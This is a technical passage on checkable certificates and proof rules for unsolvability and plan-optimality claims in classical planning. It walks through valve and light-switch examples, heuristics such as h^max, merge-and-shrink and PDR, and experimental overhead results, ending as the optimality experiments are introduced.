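For the valve task, let N be the set of states that satisfy the A clause and the B clause, meaning that neither valve is both open and closed. N contains the initial state, and no action leads out of it, because each action that sets one of a valve's two variables deletes the other. By D7, the seven states outside N, in which at least one valve is both open and closed, are dead.

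Let T be the set of states that satisfy only the interlock clause. Only two transitions leave T: open-A from {openB, closedA, closedB} and open-B from {openA, closedA, closedB}. Both lead to a state where one valve is still both open and closed, so that state is outside N and therefore dead. This gives the basic statement T[A] ⊆ T ∪ Nᶜ. T contains no goal state, so T is dead by D6. T also contains the initial state, so the task is unsolvable.

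The whole proof takes eleven lines, more than before, but it establishes separately that the nonsense states cannot occur and that the interlock works in the states that can occur. A planner could obtain these two facts from different techniques without finding one set that combines them.

The proof above assumes that N and T have the same type of representation, since B2 to B5 require this of all sets that the planner defines. For BDDs, the variable order must also be the same. Only B1 can compare sets in different representations, so proofs use it to connect separate subproofs.

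Suppose the planner described N as a 2CNF formula but T as a BDD. It cannot simply claim that some BDD lies inside Nᶜ, because B1 does not allow complements when the representations differ. It can work with smaller sets instead:

1. Let P be the 2CNF formula openB ∧ closedB. The statement P ⊆ Nᶜ uses only one type of representation, so B1 allows it, and P is dead by D3.
2. Let Q be a BDD for the same states as P. The statement Q ⊆ P connects the two representations. The checker confirms it by testing whether Q entails each clause of P, and Q is then dead by D3.
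3. The same steps for openA ∧ closedA give a dead BDD Q′.
4. A BDD for the union of these states, W, is dead because W ⊆ Q ∪ Q′ (B2, D2 and D3).
5. The statement T[A] ⊆ T ∪ W now uses only BDDs, and the proof continues as before.

B1 has limits even without complements. A checker can efficiently test whether a BDD lies inside a Horn or 2CNF set, but no efficient test is available for whether a Horn or 2CNF set lies inside a BDD, or whether one BDD lies inside another with a different variable order. Explicit lists are more flexible because the checker can test whether a dead set contains each listed state, however that set is represented.

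Eriksson and colleagues give a general construction for planners that search with several heuristics, where each heuristic may need a different representation to explain why it considers a state a dead end. Let E be the set of states that the search expanded, meaning those whose successors it generated, and let d₁, …, dₙ be the dead ends where it stopped. For each dᵢ, the planner writes a subproof that {dᵢ} is dead. It then builds the lists {d₁}, {d₁, d₂} and so on, using B2, D2 and D3 to show that each is dead. Let D be the final list. Every successor of an expanded state is in E or D, so E[A] ⊆ E ∪ D. Since E also contains no goal state, D6 shows that E is dead. The initial state is in E, so the task is unsolvable.

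A proof can use BDDs for some dead ends and Horn or 2CNF formulas for others, so it covers the combination of merge-and-shrink and h² that inductive certificates could not handle.

Forward and backward arguments can also build on each other. A method by Vidal Alcázar and Álvaro Torralba alternates between the two directions, looking for pairs of conditions that never hold together in any state on a plan. In round k, let Sₖ be the set of states that contain none of the pairs found so far. A forward round uses D7 and a backward round uses D8, both with the complement of Sₖ₋₁ as the dead set S′. In the valve task, the first forward round finds the three pairs that the clauses of S forbid. Every goal state contains one of these pairs, so all goal states are dead and the task is unsolvable.

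### What changes compared with an inductive certificate

The eight-line pattern turns any inductive certificate into a proof in linear time. Every unsolvable task has an inductive certificate, so every unsolvable task has a proof in the new system. The system is complete in this sense even if it cannot prove every true statement about dead states. It is sound because its individual rules and basic statements are correct. Nicodemus used Lean 4, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove soundness and completeness for the rules in Eriksson's thesis.

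Certificates made of several sets are harder to translate. An r-disjunctive or r-conjunctive certificate can use different sets for different actions, whereas the rules from 2018 always consider all actions at once. Eriksson's thesis therefore adds twelve rules, eight from basic set theory and four for splitting and combining sets of actions or states. It also broadens the basic statements and renumbers them, so that B4 connects representations and B5 compares sets of actions. (Rules about plan costs followed in 2023.)

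With these additions, the proof for a family of m sets takes on the order of m² + |A| · m · r steps, where |A| is the number of actions. The proof can be much longer than the certificate because it includes reasoning that the definition of an r-disjunctive or r-conjunctive certificate leaves implicit. Eriksson sees an advantage in making this reasoning explicit, since each small rule is easier to prove correct than the whole concept of such a certificate, but the proof takes longer to check.

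A proof also makes errors easier to locate. If a planner used T instead of S in the eight-line proof, lines 1 to 3 would pass and line 4 would fail, because open-A can lead out of T. A checker for inductive certificates would find the same fault in such a small task, since it performs the same test. A proof helps more when a planner has discarded thousands of states for various reasons, because the fault is then in one line of one subproof, such as the subproof for a single dead end.

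Eriksson and colleagues found a case like this when they tested proofs from a planner by Steinmetz and Hoffmann, which improves its heuristic during the search by learning from dead ends. At first, the checker rejected the proofs in two domains. The program computed a stronger heuristic than the one described in the planner's paper, which also used pairs of variables that can never be true together. The proofs did not mention these pairs, so some steps lacked a justification. Adding the pairs to the proofs solved the problem.

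## How planners write unsolvability certificates, and what it costs

In that case the planner discarded states for a reason it did not record. A certifying planner must record a checkable reason for every part of the state space it leaves unexplored, and the form of that reason depends on the planning method.

### Blind and symbolic search

Forward blind search, which has no estimate of the distance to the goal, expands every state it reaches from the initial state. If it runs out of states without finding a goal state, the expanded states are exactly the reachable ones, and they form an inductive certificate. The planner can build a BDD for them during the search, starting with the empty set and adding each state it expands. Eriksson proves that adding one state to a BDD over n variables creates at most n new nodes. Horn and 2CNF formulas are unsuitable here because they cannot generally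 express a growing union of states.

A backward search starts from the goal condition and works out what must have been true one action earlier. In the valve task, open-A could complete the goal {openA, openB} from any state that contains closedA, closedB and openB. Likewise, open-B could complete it from any state that contains closedA, closedB and openA. One step further back, the search finds only states that already contain both openA and openB, so it stops with three conditions, none of which holds in the initial state. For each condition, the planner writes a clause that forbids it:

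(¬openA ∨ ¬openB) ∧ (¬closedA ∨ ¬closedB ∨ ¬openB) ∧ (¬closedA ∨ ¬closedB ∨ ¬openA)

This is a Horn formula, since no clause contains an unnegated variable. It describes the ten states from which the goal is unreachable, and this set is the largest certificate the task has. A BDD would be a poor choice for this kind of backward search, because building it can take time exponential in the number of conditions.

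Symbolic search expands whole sets of states at once and usually represents them as BDDs. To avoid repeating work, it already keeps a BDD of everything it has expanded. When a forward search ends, that BDD is the certificate. After a backward search, the planner takes its complement, which takes constant time. A search from both ends uses the certificate from whichever direction ran out of new states. Certification therefore adds almost no work to blind symbolic search. The best symbolic planners also use heuristics and pruning. Eriksson expects these additions to be certifiable too, but does not work out the details.

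### A reason for every dead end

Most planners use a heuristic, an estimate of the remaining cost to the goal. If the heuristic returns infinity for a state, the planner treats the state as a dead end and does not expand it. The expanded states alone then no longer form an inductive set, because some actions lead from them to dead ends. The planner therefore also needs, for each dead end, an inductive set that contains it but no goal state.

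Both certificate formats can combine these sets. A 1-disjunctive certificate, however, needs a separate set for each expanded state. If one set held them all, an action could lead from two of them to dead ends in different sets, and no single set would cover both successors. The proof system instead first proves that all the dead ends are dead, so it can put all the expanded states into one BDD and test that BDD once per action.

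How a planner finds an inductive set for a dead end depends on the heuristic.

**Delete relaxation.** Heuristics such as h^max ignore delete effects, so a variable that becomes true stays true. Starting from the state being evaluated, the planner applies every applicable action until nothing new becomes true. Let U be the set of variables that are still false. If U contains a goal variable, the state is a dead end. The inductive set consists of all states in which every variable in U is false, so its formula is just a list of negated variables. No action leads out of this set, because any action that adds a variable from U must also have a precondition in U. Otherwise the relaxed computation would have applied it.

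In the nonsense state {openA}, valve B is neither open nor closed. Opening B requires closedB, and closing B, the only way to obtain closedB, requires openB. So U = {openB, closedB}, and the formula is ¬openB ∧ ¬closedB. From each of the valve task's three reachable states, however, the relaxed task can reach its goal, because without delete effects closedA remains true after open-A and open-B still applies. A search with h^max therefore finds no dead ends among them and expands all three.

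**Critical paths.** The h^m heuristics extend h² from pairs to combinations of up to m variables. In the valve task, h² finds the three pairs that the clauses of the worked example forbid. One pair, openA with openB, is the goal, so h² returns infinity for the initial state and the planner expands no states. The certificate is the formula made of those three clauses.

The formula is Horn for any m, and also 2CNF if m is at most 2. With BDDs, the planner writes one small diagram per clause, which gives a 1-conjunctive certificate. Landmark heuristics use conditions that every plan must achieve at some point. Almost all of them derive these conditions from delete relaxation or h^m, so the same formulas cover their dead ends.

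Steinmetz and Hoffmann's clause-learning search uses a relative of h^m that considers a chosen collection of variable combinations of any size, and it learns by enlarging this collection. The planner can continue until the heuristic recognises the initial state as unsolvable. One Horn formula then justifies the answer, and the certificate need not mention the states visited. If the planner stops earlier, it has to justify each discarded state separately. It also has to evaluate the heuristic on states that it would normally discard using learned clauses alone, because the certificate needs the full evaluation.

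**Abstractions.** A pattern database keeps only some of a task's SAS+ variables and computes the distance to the goal in the smaller task. In the valve task, a pattern with only valve A does not capture the conflict, because A can open when the other valve is ignored. With both valves in the pattern, the planner finds that (open, open) is unreachable from the other three combinations.

Merge-and-shrink is more general. It starts with a small transition system for each variable, then repeatedly merges two of them and shrinks the result by grouping states together. It records these steps in a series of tables. By working backward through the tables, the planner can build a BDD of all the dead ends the heuristic finds, which are the states where it returns infinity. The planner does this only once, in time linear in the size of the tables and in the largest number of values any variable has.

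The construction requires a linear merge strategy, in which each merge involves at least one original, single-variable system. The planner must also switch off a common optimisation that assigns infinity to states it knows are unreachable from the initial state. A goal may still be reachable from those states, so including them would invalidate the certificate.

### Traps

Trapper, an algorithm by Lipovetzky, Muise and Geffner, looks for dead ends before the search begins. It collects small sets of variables and removes some until every successor of a state containing one of the remaining sets also contains one. The formula "the state contains at least one of these sets" is then a trap, since no action leads out of it.

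For example, closedA ∨ closedB is a trap in the valve task. Opening a valve requires the other to be closed and leaves it closed, and closing a valve makes closedA or closedB true. But this trap is not a certificate by itself, because it is also true in the goal state {openA, openB, closedA}, where valve A is both open and closed. Trapper relies on h² to exclude such states, so its certificate must also justify the h² pairs.

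Eriksson and colleagues do this by combining each remaining set with all the clauses from h². In the valve example, one formula is the conjunction of closedA and the three clauses, and the other is the conjunction of closedB and the same clauses. The two formulas form a 1-disjunctive certificate. Repeating the clauses in every formula makes the certificate quadratic in size. A proof could include the clauses only once, but Eriksson found that the 2019 rules lacked a simple law about sets that the argument needs.

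### Property directed reachability

Early work on certificates did not cover planners that translate tasks into propositional formulas. Such planners usually rule out only plans up to some length. Property directed reachability (PDR), which Aaron Bradley proposed in 2011 for analysing transition systems and Martin Suda adapted to planning in 2014, can rule out plans of every length.

PDR keeps a series of formulas called layers. Layer 0 describes the goal states, and layer i describes a set that includes every state that can reach a goal in at most i steps. In round n, the algorithm tries to move from the initial state through layers n − 1, n − 2 and so on to layer 0. Whenever it gets stuck in a state, it finds a general reason and adds a clause to the layers that excludes all states to which that reason applies. If two neighbouring layers become equal, going further back from the goal adds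 no states, so the task is unsolvable.

The valve task takes two rounds:

1. Layer 0 is openA ∧ openB. No action leads from the initial state to a goal state, because both valves are closed and an action can open only one. PDR adds openA ∨ openB to layer 1.
2. In the second round, open-A leads to {openA, closedB}, which satisfies layer 1. From there PDR is stuck, because openB is false and open-B requires closedA. It adds openB ∨ closedA to layer 1. Trying open-B first leads to the mirror-image clause, openA ∨ closedB.
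3. Now neither successor of the initial state satisfies layer 1, so PDR adds openA ∨ openB to layer 2.
4. At the end of the round, PDR tests whether the other two clauses of layer 1 also belong in layer 2. They do, because every state from which an action leads into layer 1 satisfies them. The layers are equal, and PDR reports that the task is unsolvable.

The final layer is (openA ∨ openB) ∧ (openB ∨ closedA) ∧ (openA ∨ closedB). It describes the same eight states as the set Z in the backward proof of the previous section, so that proof applies unchanged.

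In STRIPS, extra true variables never stop an action from applying or a goal from holding. Eriksson and Helmert use this fact to show that the final layer contains only clauses without negations. Such a formula is dual-Horn, meaning that each clause has at most one negated variable, and it is as easy to check as a Horn formula. The existing proof rules suffice, and the checker only has to support one more type of formula.

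Certificates for tasks with negative preconditions are harder to check. If the interlock required openB to be false instead of using a closedB variable, the layers could contain arbitrary clauses. Checking them would then be as hard as proving that a formula is unsatisfiable, and PDR uses a SAT solver for this. Eriksson and Helmert add basic statements that come with the SAT solver's proofs, which the certificate checker can pass to a SAT proof checker. The planner already has most of these proofs. When PDR adds a clause to a layer, the solver has just shown that no state violating the clause has a successor in the layer below. Layers only gain clauses, so they describe fewer and fewer states, and the proof remains valid for the final layer.

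### Measurements

Four sets of experiments measure the overhead of certificates. Eriksson and colleagues published the first two in 2017 and 2018, and the others appear in Eriksson's 2019 thesis and in Eriksson and Helmert's 2020 study of PDR. All use unsolvable tasks, mainly from the 2016 competition and earlier research collections. The planner always had 30 minutes per task. The checker had four hours, except in the 2020 study, where it had two. The memory limit was 2 GiB, or 3.5 GiB in the thesis.

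The table shows how many tasks each planner solved without writing a certificate, how many it solved and certified within the same limits, and how many of those certificates the checker confirmed in time.

| Runs | Method | Format | Solved | Certified | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, 702 tasks | h^max | inductive | 212 | 136 | 123 |
| | merge-and-shrink | inductive | 223 | 191 | 155 |
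| 2018, 697 tasks | h^max | proof | 211 | 168 | 167 |
| | merge-and-shrink | proof | 230 | 191 | 184 |
| | h² | proof | 183 | 177 | 177 |
| | h² and merge-and-shrink | proof | 204 | 199 | 195 |
| | clause learning | proof | 385 | 386 | 383 |
| 2019, 697 tasks | h^max | inductive | 225 | 175 | 146 |
| | h^max | proof | 225 | 172 | 156 |
| | merge-and-shrink | inductive | 242 | 207 | 187 |
| | merge-and-shrink | proof | 242 | 212 | 198 |
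| | h² | proof | 185 | 185 | 185 |
| | h² and merge-and-shrink | proof | 209 | 209 | 209 |
| | clause learning | proof | 388 | 388 | 387 |
| 2020, 664 tasks | PDR without a SAT solver | proof | 388 | 384 | 382 |

Eriksson and Helmert give 704 as the total for 2020, but their figures for individual domains add up to 664. The difference equals the combined size of the two domains they excluded because PDR did not support their negative preconditions. They did not test the variant that attaches SAT proofs, so its overhead is unknown.

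The loss is largest for h^max. In the thesis, the planner solved 225 tasks with this heuristic, but only 156 ended with a confirmed proof. Because h^max is quick to compute and needs no preparation, the planner spends almost all its time visiting new states, each of which it must log. Merge-and-shrink spends much of its time building its abstraction, which certification doesn't slow down, so the overhead is usually noticeable only on larger tasks. The h² heuristic is so slow that the planner visits few states per second, and writing the proof adds relatively little time. Low overhead therefore doesn't imply a good planner. In 2019, h² certified every task it solved, but it solved 40 fewer than h^max.

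Clause learning and PDR are both strong, and certifying their results adds little overhead because they end with one general reason for unsolvability and do not have to list the states they visited. PDR's certificates average less than 0.5 MiB, and its certifying version was never much slower than the original. On the same tasks, certificates from h^max and merge-and-shrink were up to five orders of magnitude larger.

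The benchmark set favours these two methods, however. Three domains with tight resource limits (nomystery, rovers and tpp) supply 399 of the 697 tasks in the thesis. They account for 326 of the 388 tasks that clause learning solved, and for 309 of the 388 that PDR solved in the later experiment. Half of the tasks that merge-and-shrink solved came from other domains. The results are therefore weak evidence of how compact the certificates would be on tasks with a different structure.

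### Size and checking time

Inductive certificates in the thesis range from a few KiB to more than 8.5 GiB and average about 530 MiB. A proof needs several lines for each dead end, whereas an inductive certificate needs a set and successor information for each expanded state. Proofs therefore tend to be larger than inductive certificates if most of the visited states are dead ends, and smaller otherwise. In the most extreme case from 2018, a merge-and-shrink proof took 60 KiB and the corresponding inductive certificate took 19.2 GiB.

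Proofs have a clearer advantage in checking. In Eriksson's comparison, the proof checker was often ten times faster than the inductive certificate checker, and in extreme cases a thousand times faster. To check an inductive certificate for a heuristic search, the checker essentially has to repeat the search state by state, whereas the proof checker handles all expanded states as one BDD. On tasks for which the planner wrote both kinds of certificate, the proof checker finished 15 that the other checker could not, and failed on only one that the other checker finished.

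Checking can still take much longer than planning. Of the 175 inductive certificates for h^max in the thesis, 29 were still unconfirmed after four hours, eight times the planner's time limit. These checks used a hint file, written by the planner, that names the set containing the successor for each expanded state and action. Without the hints, the checker had to search the whole family for that set, and it confirmed only 66 certificates instead of 146.

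The thesis version that stores a BDD for each expanded state used on average 2.45 times as much memory as the ordinary planner. Writing each state directly to a file reduced this to about 1.01 times, but made the files more than twice as large on average, because BDDs kept together in memory can share nodes. The checker ran out of memory on 14 merge-and-shrink proofs, each with more than 3.5 million dead ends.

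Neither proofs nor inductive certificates were consistently faster to write. In 2018, proofs were an order of magnitude faster to produce on the harder h^max tasks. In the thesis, the planner wrote 175 inductive certificates and 172 proofs for h^max, and was usually faster with inductive certificates. Eriksson still prefers proofs for general use because they are faster to check and can combine several heuristics.

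### Methods that resisted certification

Merge-and-shrink becomes a problem when the merges are not linear. Eriksson cites a result by Helmert, Röger and Sievers that the decision diagram for such a heuristic can grow faster than any polynomial in the size of its tables. A master's thesis from the same research group suggested, without a formal proof, that a more general kind of diagram would not help either.

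The team behind the competition winner Aidos introduced dead-end potentials, which assign each state a number that no action can increase. If the initial state has a lower number than every goal state, the task is unsolvable. For example, the number could be a truck's fuel level when no action adds fuel and the goal requires more than the truck has at the start. The states whose number is at most that of the initial state form an inductive set, but in 2019 Eriksson did not know how to write this set as a formula that the checker could handle.

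Partial-order reduction raises a different problem. If a plan has to turn on several light switches, their order does not matter, so a planner can fix one order and ignore the others. The skipped states are redundant but not necessarily dead, since they may lie on plans, and they need not share any property that would make them an inductive set. Pruning based on symmetry, or on knowing that one state is at least as good as another, is similar. All these methods rely on the fact that if a plan exists through a skipped state, another plan exists elsewhere. The rules about dead states cannot directly express this.

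Certificates would be especially useful for partial-order reduction, because several published algorithms of this type were flawed, as Eriksson and colleagues pointed out in 2017.

Traditional SAT planners could in principle prove unsolvability by combining a bound on the length of the shortest plan with a proof that no plan within that bound exists. Eriksson and Helmert note that to certify this, a planner would have to justify the bound, the SAT solver's answer and the step that combines them. The experiments also left out tasks with conditional effects, in which an action's outcome depends on the state (seven tasks in the thesis).

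### Adoption

The certifying planners in these experiments are modified versions of Fast Downward, Steinmetz and Hoffmann's clause-learning planner, and Suda's PDR planner. The researchers published the modified code with their results. Eriksson and colleagues also used part of their 2020 tutorial to show developers how to make their own planners produce certificates.

Competition rules gave developers little incentive to produce certificates. The 2016 Unsolvability competition did not ask for them. SAT competitions require certificates, but Eriksson and Helmert, writing in 2020, mentioned no planning competition that did. The measurements end in 2020, so they do not cover planners released since. From 2023, researchers also developed certificates showing that a plan has the lowest possible cost.

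## Proving a plan optimal by compilation or by cost rules

An unsolvability certificate shows that a task has no plan, but a planner may also claim that no plan costs less than the one it found. Confirming this second claim takes two checks. A validator such as VAL simulates the plan and adds up its cost, and a proof establishes a lower bound on the cost of every plan. The plan is optimal if its cost equals the lower bound; otherwise, the question remains open. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which the program that checks the lower bound takes the plan's cost from the validator instead of the planner, so a mistake in the planner's own cost total does not affect the check.

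The International Planning Competition has had a track for optimal planners since 2004, but its organisers had no general way to check the results. They computed the lowest costs in advance with domain-specific solvers given generous time and memory, or proved lower bounds on paper. Neither approach helps with a task from a new domain. *Optimality Certificates for Classical Planning* (Mugdan, Christen and Eriksson, 2023) proposes two methods that work for any STRIPS task. The compilation method builds a cost limit into the task and certifies that the resulting task is unsolvable. The cost rules prove lower bounds directly.

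### Building the budget into the task

Suppose a planner has found a plan of cost C. The compilation produces a new task that has a plan exactly if the original task has a plan cheaper than C. It makes three changes:

- It adds the counter variables c₀, c₁, …, c_{C−1}. In every reachable state exactly one of them is true, and its index is the cost spent so far.
- It replaces each action a with copies aⁱ, one for each i with i + cost(a) < C. The copy aⁱ also requires cᵢ, deletes it and adds c_{i+cost(a)}.
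- It adds c₀ to the initial state.

The goal stays the same. Any sequence of actions that costs less than C has a matching sequence of copies that reaches the same state apart from the counter. Conversely, removing the counter from a plan for the new task gives a plan for the original task that costs less than C, because no copy can raise the counter to C. The new task is therefore unsolvable exactly if C is a lower bound on plan cost.

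For an example, let valve A start open, so that the initial state is {openA, closedB}, and let the goal be {openB}. The plan close-A, open-B costs 2. With C = 2 the new variables are c₀ and c₁, and each of the four actions has a single copy, which replaces c₀ with c₁. In the new initial state {openA, closedB, c₀}, only the copy of close-A applies. It leads to {closedA, closedB, c₁}, where nothing applies because every copy needs c₀. The formula

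¬openB ∧ (¬closedA ∨ ¬c₀)

is an inductive certificate for the new task. It holds in the initial state and fails in every goal state. No copy leads out of the set it describes, because each copy deletes c₀, and the only one that adds openB needs closedA and c₀ together.

This method works with any optimal planner because it uses only the plan's cost. A different program can produce the certificate. Mugdan and colleagues recommend the method as a fallback for planners that cannot certify their own reasoning.

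The new task can be very large if costs are large. A plan cost of 1,000,000 takes seven digits to write, but the compilation needs a million counter variables and up to a million copies of each action, so Dold and colleagues describe the growth as exponential in the size of the task. A binary counter avoids this growth. Helmert and Schindler (2026), in *A Comparison of Unsolvability Certificates in Planning and Model Checking*, translate a planning task with a cost bound into a hardware circuit that stores the accumulated cost in binary, so a bound of 1,000,000 needs only 20 bits. The task description is smaller, but a search may still have to visit just as many combinations of state and cost.

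### Twenty lights

Mugdan and colleagues use a simple task to show that the search can grow exponentially even if every action costs 1. The task has n lights, all initially off, each with its own switch. The goal is to turn them all on, which takes n actions.

A* search, which explores states in order of estimated total cost, solves this task easily with the LM-cut heuristic. LM-cut estimates the remaining cost from the delete relaxation, and here its estimate equals the number of lights still off. With 20 lights, A* expands 20 states and returns an optimal plan.

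To certify this result by compilation, a planner must show that 19 actions are not enough. Every combination with at least one light off is reachable in the compiled task, so there are 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 reachable states. LM-cut recognises only 20 of them as dead ends, those with 19 lights on, where no action applies, so the planner must expand the other 1,048,555.

The heuristic fails because the delete relaxation never reduces the budget. Counter variables stay true once they are true, so in the relaxed task one remaining unit of cost is enough for every remaining light. The perfect estimate for the original task is therefore useless in the new one.

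The compiled task has a short certificate: the set of states in which exactly one counter variable is true and the number of lights on is at most that variable's index. This set contains the initial state and no goal state, and no action leads out of it. A BDD can represent it with a few hundred nodes. The example is therefore evidence against searching the compiled task with this type of heuristic, and a planner with a better heuristic might find a small certificate.

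The compilation also weakens soundness, because the checker confirms that the compiled task is unsolvable, but nothing confirms that it is the right task. Suppose the true optimum is 7, a faulty planner returns a plan of cost 8, and a faulty translator builds a task that requires a plan of cost below 7 instead of below 8. That task is unsolvable, so the checker accepts the certificate and the suboptimal plan passes as optimal. In the archive that accompanies the paper, *Benchmarks, Code and Data from Mugdan et al, ICAPS 2023*, the translator is a separate script that supports only actions of cost 1.

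### Lower bounds in place of dead states

The cost rules keep most of the proof system for unsolvability described earlier, including its basic statements and its rules about sets, but replace the rules about dead states with rules about the cost of reaching the goal. For a set of states S, the statement gc(S) ≥ x means that every path from a state in S to a goal state costs at least x. If no such path exists, the statement is true for every x, including ∞.

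Unlike deadness, such a bound does not depend on the initial state. In the original valve task, the unreachable state {openA, closedA, closedB} is dead, but no bound above 1 holds for it because it is one action away from a goal state. A planner that discards states because they are unreachable has to encode their unreachability in the sets it uses.

In the table, Aᵢ is the set of actions with cost i, and m is the highest action cost.

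| Rule | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| TC | gc(S) ≥ 0 | No path has a negative cost. |
| EC | gc(∅) ≥ ∞ | Any bound holds for the empty set. |
| SC | If gc(S′) ≥ x and S ⊆ S′, then gc(S) ≥ x | A bound for a set holds for its subsets. |
| UC | If gc(S) ≥ x and gc(T) ≥ y, then gc(S ∪ T) ≥ min(x, y) | The lower of two bounds holds for the union. |
| PC | If S ∩ Goals ⊆ ∅ and, for each i from 0 to m, S[Aᵢ] ⊆ S ∪ Sᵢ and gc(Sᵢ) ≥ xᵢ, then gc(S) ≥ minᵢ (xᵢ + i) | A path out of S pays for the action that leaves S and for the rest of the way. |
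| IB | If gc({I}) ≥ x, then every plan costs at least x | A bound for the initial state is a bound for the task. |

The main rule, PC, derives a lower bound on the cost of reaching the goal from a state, using the costs of its actions and the bounds for its successors. Suppose a non-goal state s has two successors. An action of cost 6 leads to s₁, from which reaching the goal costs at least 2, and an action of cost 4 leads to s₂, from which it costs at least 5. Every path from s to the goal then costs at least min(6 + 2, 4 + 5) = 8.

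The rule extends this reasoning to sets. S contains no goal state, so any path from S to the goal must leave S. If it leaves by an action of cost i, it enters Sᵢ, and the rest of the path costs at least xᵢ. Any actions taken inside S before that cannot reduce the total cost.

Allowing successors to remain in S matters when some actions are free. Suppose two states lead to each other at cost 0, and the only other action in each state leads to the goal at cost 5. If the rule is applied to one state at a time, neither gets a bound above 0, because each bound depends on the other. If S contains both states, the free actions stay inside S, and PC gives the bound 5 in one step. The paper states the rule with i starting at 1, but its proofs start i at 0. The case i = 0 is necessary because otherwise a free action could lead from S straight to a goal state without violating any premise.

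### A lower-bound proof for two valves

The following proof shows that 2 is a lower bound when valve A starts open and the goal is {openB}. All is the set of all 16 states. S₂ contains only the initial state, {openA, closedB}, and S₁ contains that state and {closedA, closedB}.

| Line | Statement | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | gc(∅) ≥ ∞ | EC |
| 2 | gc(All) ≥ 0 | TC |
| 3 | S₁ ∩ Goals ⊆ ∅ | basic statement |
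| 4 | S₁[A₀] ⊆ S₁ ∪ ∅ | basic statement |
| 5 | S₁[A₁] ⊆ S₁ ∪ All | basic statement |
| 6 | gc(S₁) ≥ 1 | PC with lines 3, 4, 1, 5 and 2 |
| 7 | S₂ ∩ Goals ⊆ ∅ | basic statement |
| 8 | S₂[A₀] ⊆ S₂ ∪ ∅ | basic statement |
| 9 | S₂[A₁] ⊆ S₂ ∪ S₁ | basic statement |
| 10 | gc(S₂) ≥ 2 | PC with lines 7, 8, 1, 9 and 6 |
| 11 | {I} ⊆ S₂ | basic statement |
| 12 | gc({I}) ≥ 2 | SC with lines 10 and 11 |
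| 13 | Every plan costs at least 2 | IB with line 12 |

Lines 4 and 8 are trivially true because no action has zero cost. Line 9 holds because close-A is the only action that applies in the initial state, and it leads to the other state in S₁.

The same layout works for every solvable task. Let Sᵢ be the set of all states from which the goal costs at least i. For i > 0, Sᵢ contains no goal state. An action of cost j can lower the remaining cost by at most j, so it leads from Sᵢ into Sᵢ₋ⱼ. The proof works up from S₁ to the set for the optimal cost, which contains the initial state. The system is therefore complete, meaning that every correct lower bound has a proof. For the 20 lights, Sᵢ is the set of states with at least i lights off, and the proof takes 85 lines.

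A planner generally cannot write this proof directly, because it would need to know the remaining cost from every state. It has to find other sets that satisfy the same conditions, and an optimal search produces such sets.

### How A* search argues that its plan is optimal

For every state s it has reached, A* records g(s), the cost of the lowest-cost known path from the initial state, and h(s), the heuristic's estimate of the remaining cost to a goal. It expands the state with the lowest sum g(s) + h(s) and stops when that state is a goal state. The plan it finds is optimal if the heuristic is admissible, meaning that h(s) is never higher than the true remaining cost.

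Let C be the cost of the returned plan. When the search stops, it has expanded every seen state with g(s) + h(s) < C, and none of these is a goal state. As long as a plan passes only through states whose sum is below C, the search has expanded them and seen their successors, and g is at most the cost of the plan's actions so far. Since every plan ends in a goal state, it must reach a state s with g(s) + h(s) ≥ C. The actions leading to s cost at least g(s) and the remaining actions cost at least h(s), so every plan costs at least C.

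The argument treats states differently according to their sum, and so does the proof that Mugdan and colleagues construct. They define two families of sets over the states that the search has seen:

- Gᵢ contains the states with g(s) + h(s) < C and C − g(s) ≥ i.
- Hᵢ contains the states with g(s) + h(s) ≥ C and h(s) ≥ i.

For each state s in an H set, the heuristic must supply a subproof that gc({s}) ≥ h(s). UC then combines these subproofs into gc(Hᵢ) ≥ i. For the G sets, basic statements establish that if j < i, each successor of a state in Gᵢ under an action of cost j is in Gᵢ₋ⱼ or Hᵢ₋ⱼ. PC uses these statements to derive gc(Gᵢ) ≥ i, in order from i = 1 to C. The initial state has g = 0, so it is in G_C or H_C, and the proof ends as in the valve example.

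Without a heuristic, h is 0 everywhere and the search expands every state it can reach at a cost below C. The H sets are then unnecessary. Such a blind search would produce the valve proof above. S₂ contains the states for which the proof gives a lower bound of 2 on the remaining cost, and S₁ contains those with a lower bound of at least 1.

The planner can represent all the G and H sets as BDDs. For a blind search, the number of lines is proportional to C times the highest action cost. Mugdan and colleagues count this as efficient, which is reasonable if costs are small. But if a task's only action costs 1,000,000 and reaches the goal, the search expands one state while the layout requires about 10¹² inclusion statements. Skipping costs that no action has and merging identical sets would remove nearly all of them, but PC as written requires a premise for every cost up to the maximum.

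### The subproofs of the h^max heuristic

Each heuristic needs its own method for writing subproofs, and the paper works out the method for one, h^max. For a state s, this heuristic computes a cost c(v) for every variable v. If v is true in s, c(v) is 0. Otherwise, c(v) is the minimum, over all actions that add v, of the action's cost plus the highest cost among its preconditions. The heuristic ignores delete effects. The estimate h^max(s) is the highest cost among the goal variables.

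In the valve example, openA and closedB cost 0 because they hold in the initial state. closedA costs 1, using close-A. openB costs 2, because open-B costs 1 and its higher-cost precondition, closedA, costs another 1. The estimate is 2, which is the optimal cost.

For the subproof, let Sᵢ be the set of states in which every true variable v has c(v) ≤ h^max(s) − i. In the example, S₁ now contains the eight states that satisfy ¬openB, and S₂ contains the four that satisfy ¬openB ∧ ¬closedA. Previously, S₁ contained two states and S₂ contained one. The 13 lines above are correct with these larger sets and need no other change.

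The construction works in general for two reasons:

- Some goal variable costs h^max(s), and a state in Sᵢ with i > 0 contains no variable that expensive, so Sᵢ contains no goal state.
- If an action of cost j applies in Sᵢ, its preconditions cost at most h^max(s) − i each. Any variable it adds then costs at most h^max(s) − i + j, so the successor is in Sᵢ₋ⱼ.

Each set is a conjunction of negated variables, and the size of its BDD is at most linear in the number of variables. The number of subproofs is a bigger problem. In a task where every action costs 1, a subproof for a state with estimate k takes 4k + 2 lines if the subproofs share lines 1 and 2. A million unexpanded states with an estimate of 10 would therefore need 42 million lines.

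In the valve example, the initial state has g + h = 2 = C, so it belongs to H₂ and the G sets are empty. The heuristic's subproof for this one state is almost the whole certificate, so a good heuristic can make a proof very short. For the lights, h^max is a poor heuristic because its estimate is 1 in every state with a light off, and A* has to expand 1,048,555 states. The compiled task required the same number, but here the planner has to expand them anyway to find its plan.

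### What the experiment measured

Mugdan and colleagues added both methods to the planner Fast Downward and ran them on the STRIPS tasks of the planning competitions. Every action costs 1 in 1190 of these tasks, and action costs vary in the other 637. Each run had 30 minutes and 3.5 GiB of memory, and the checker, an extended version of Helve, had four hours per certificate.

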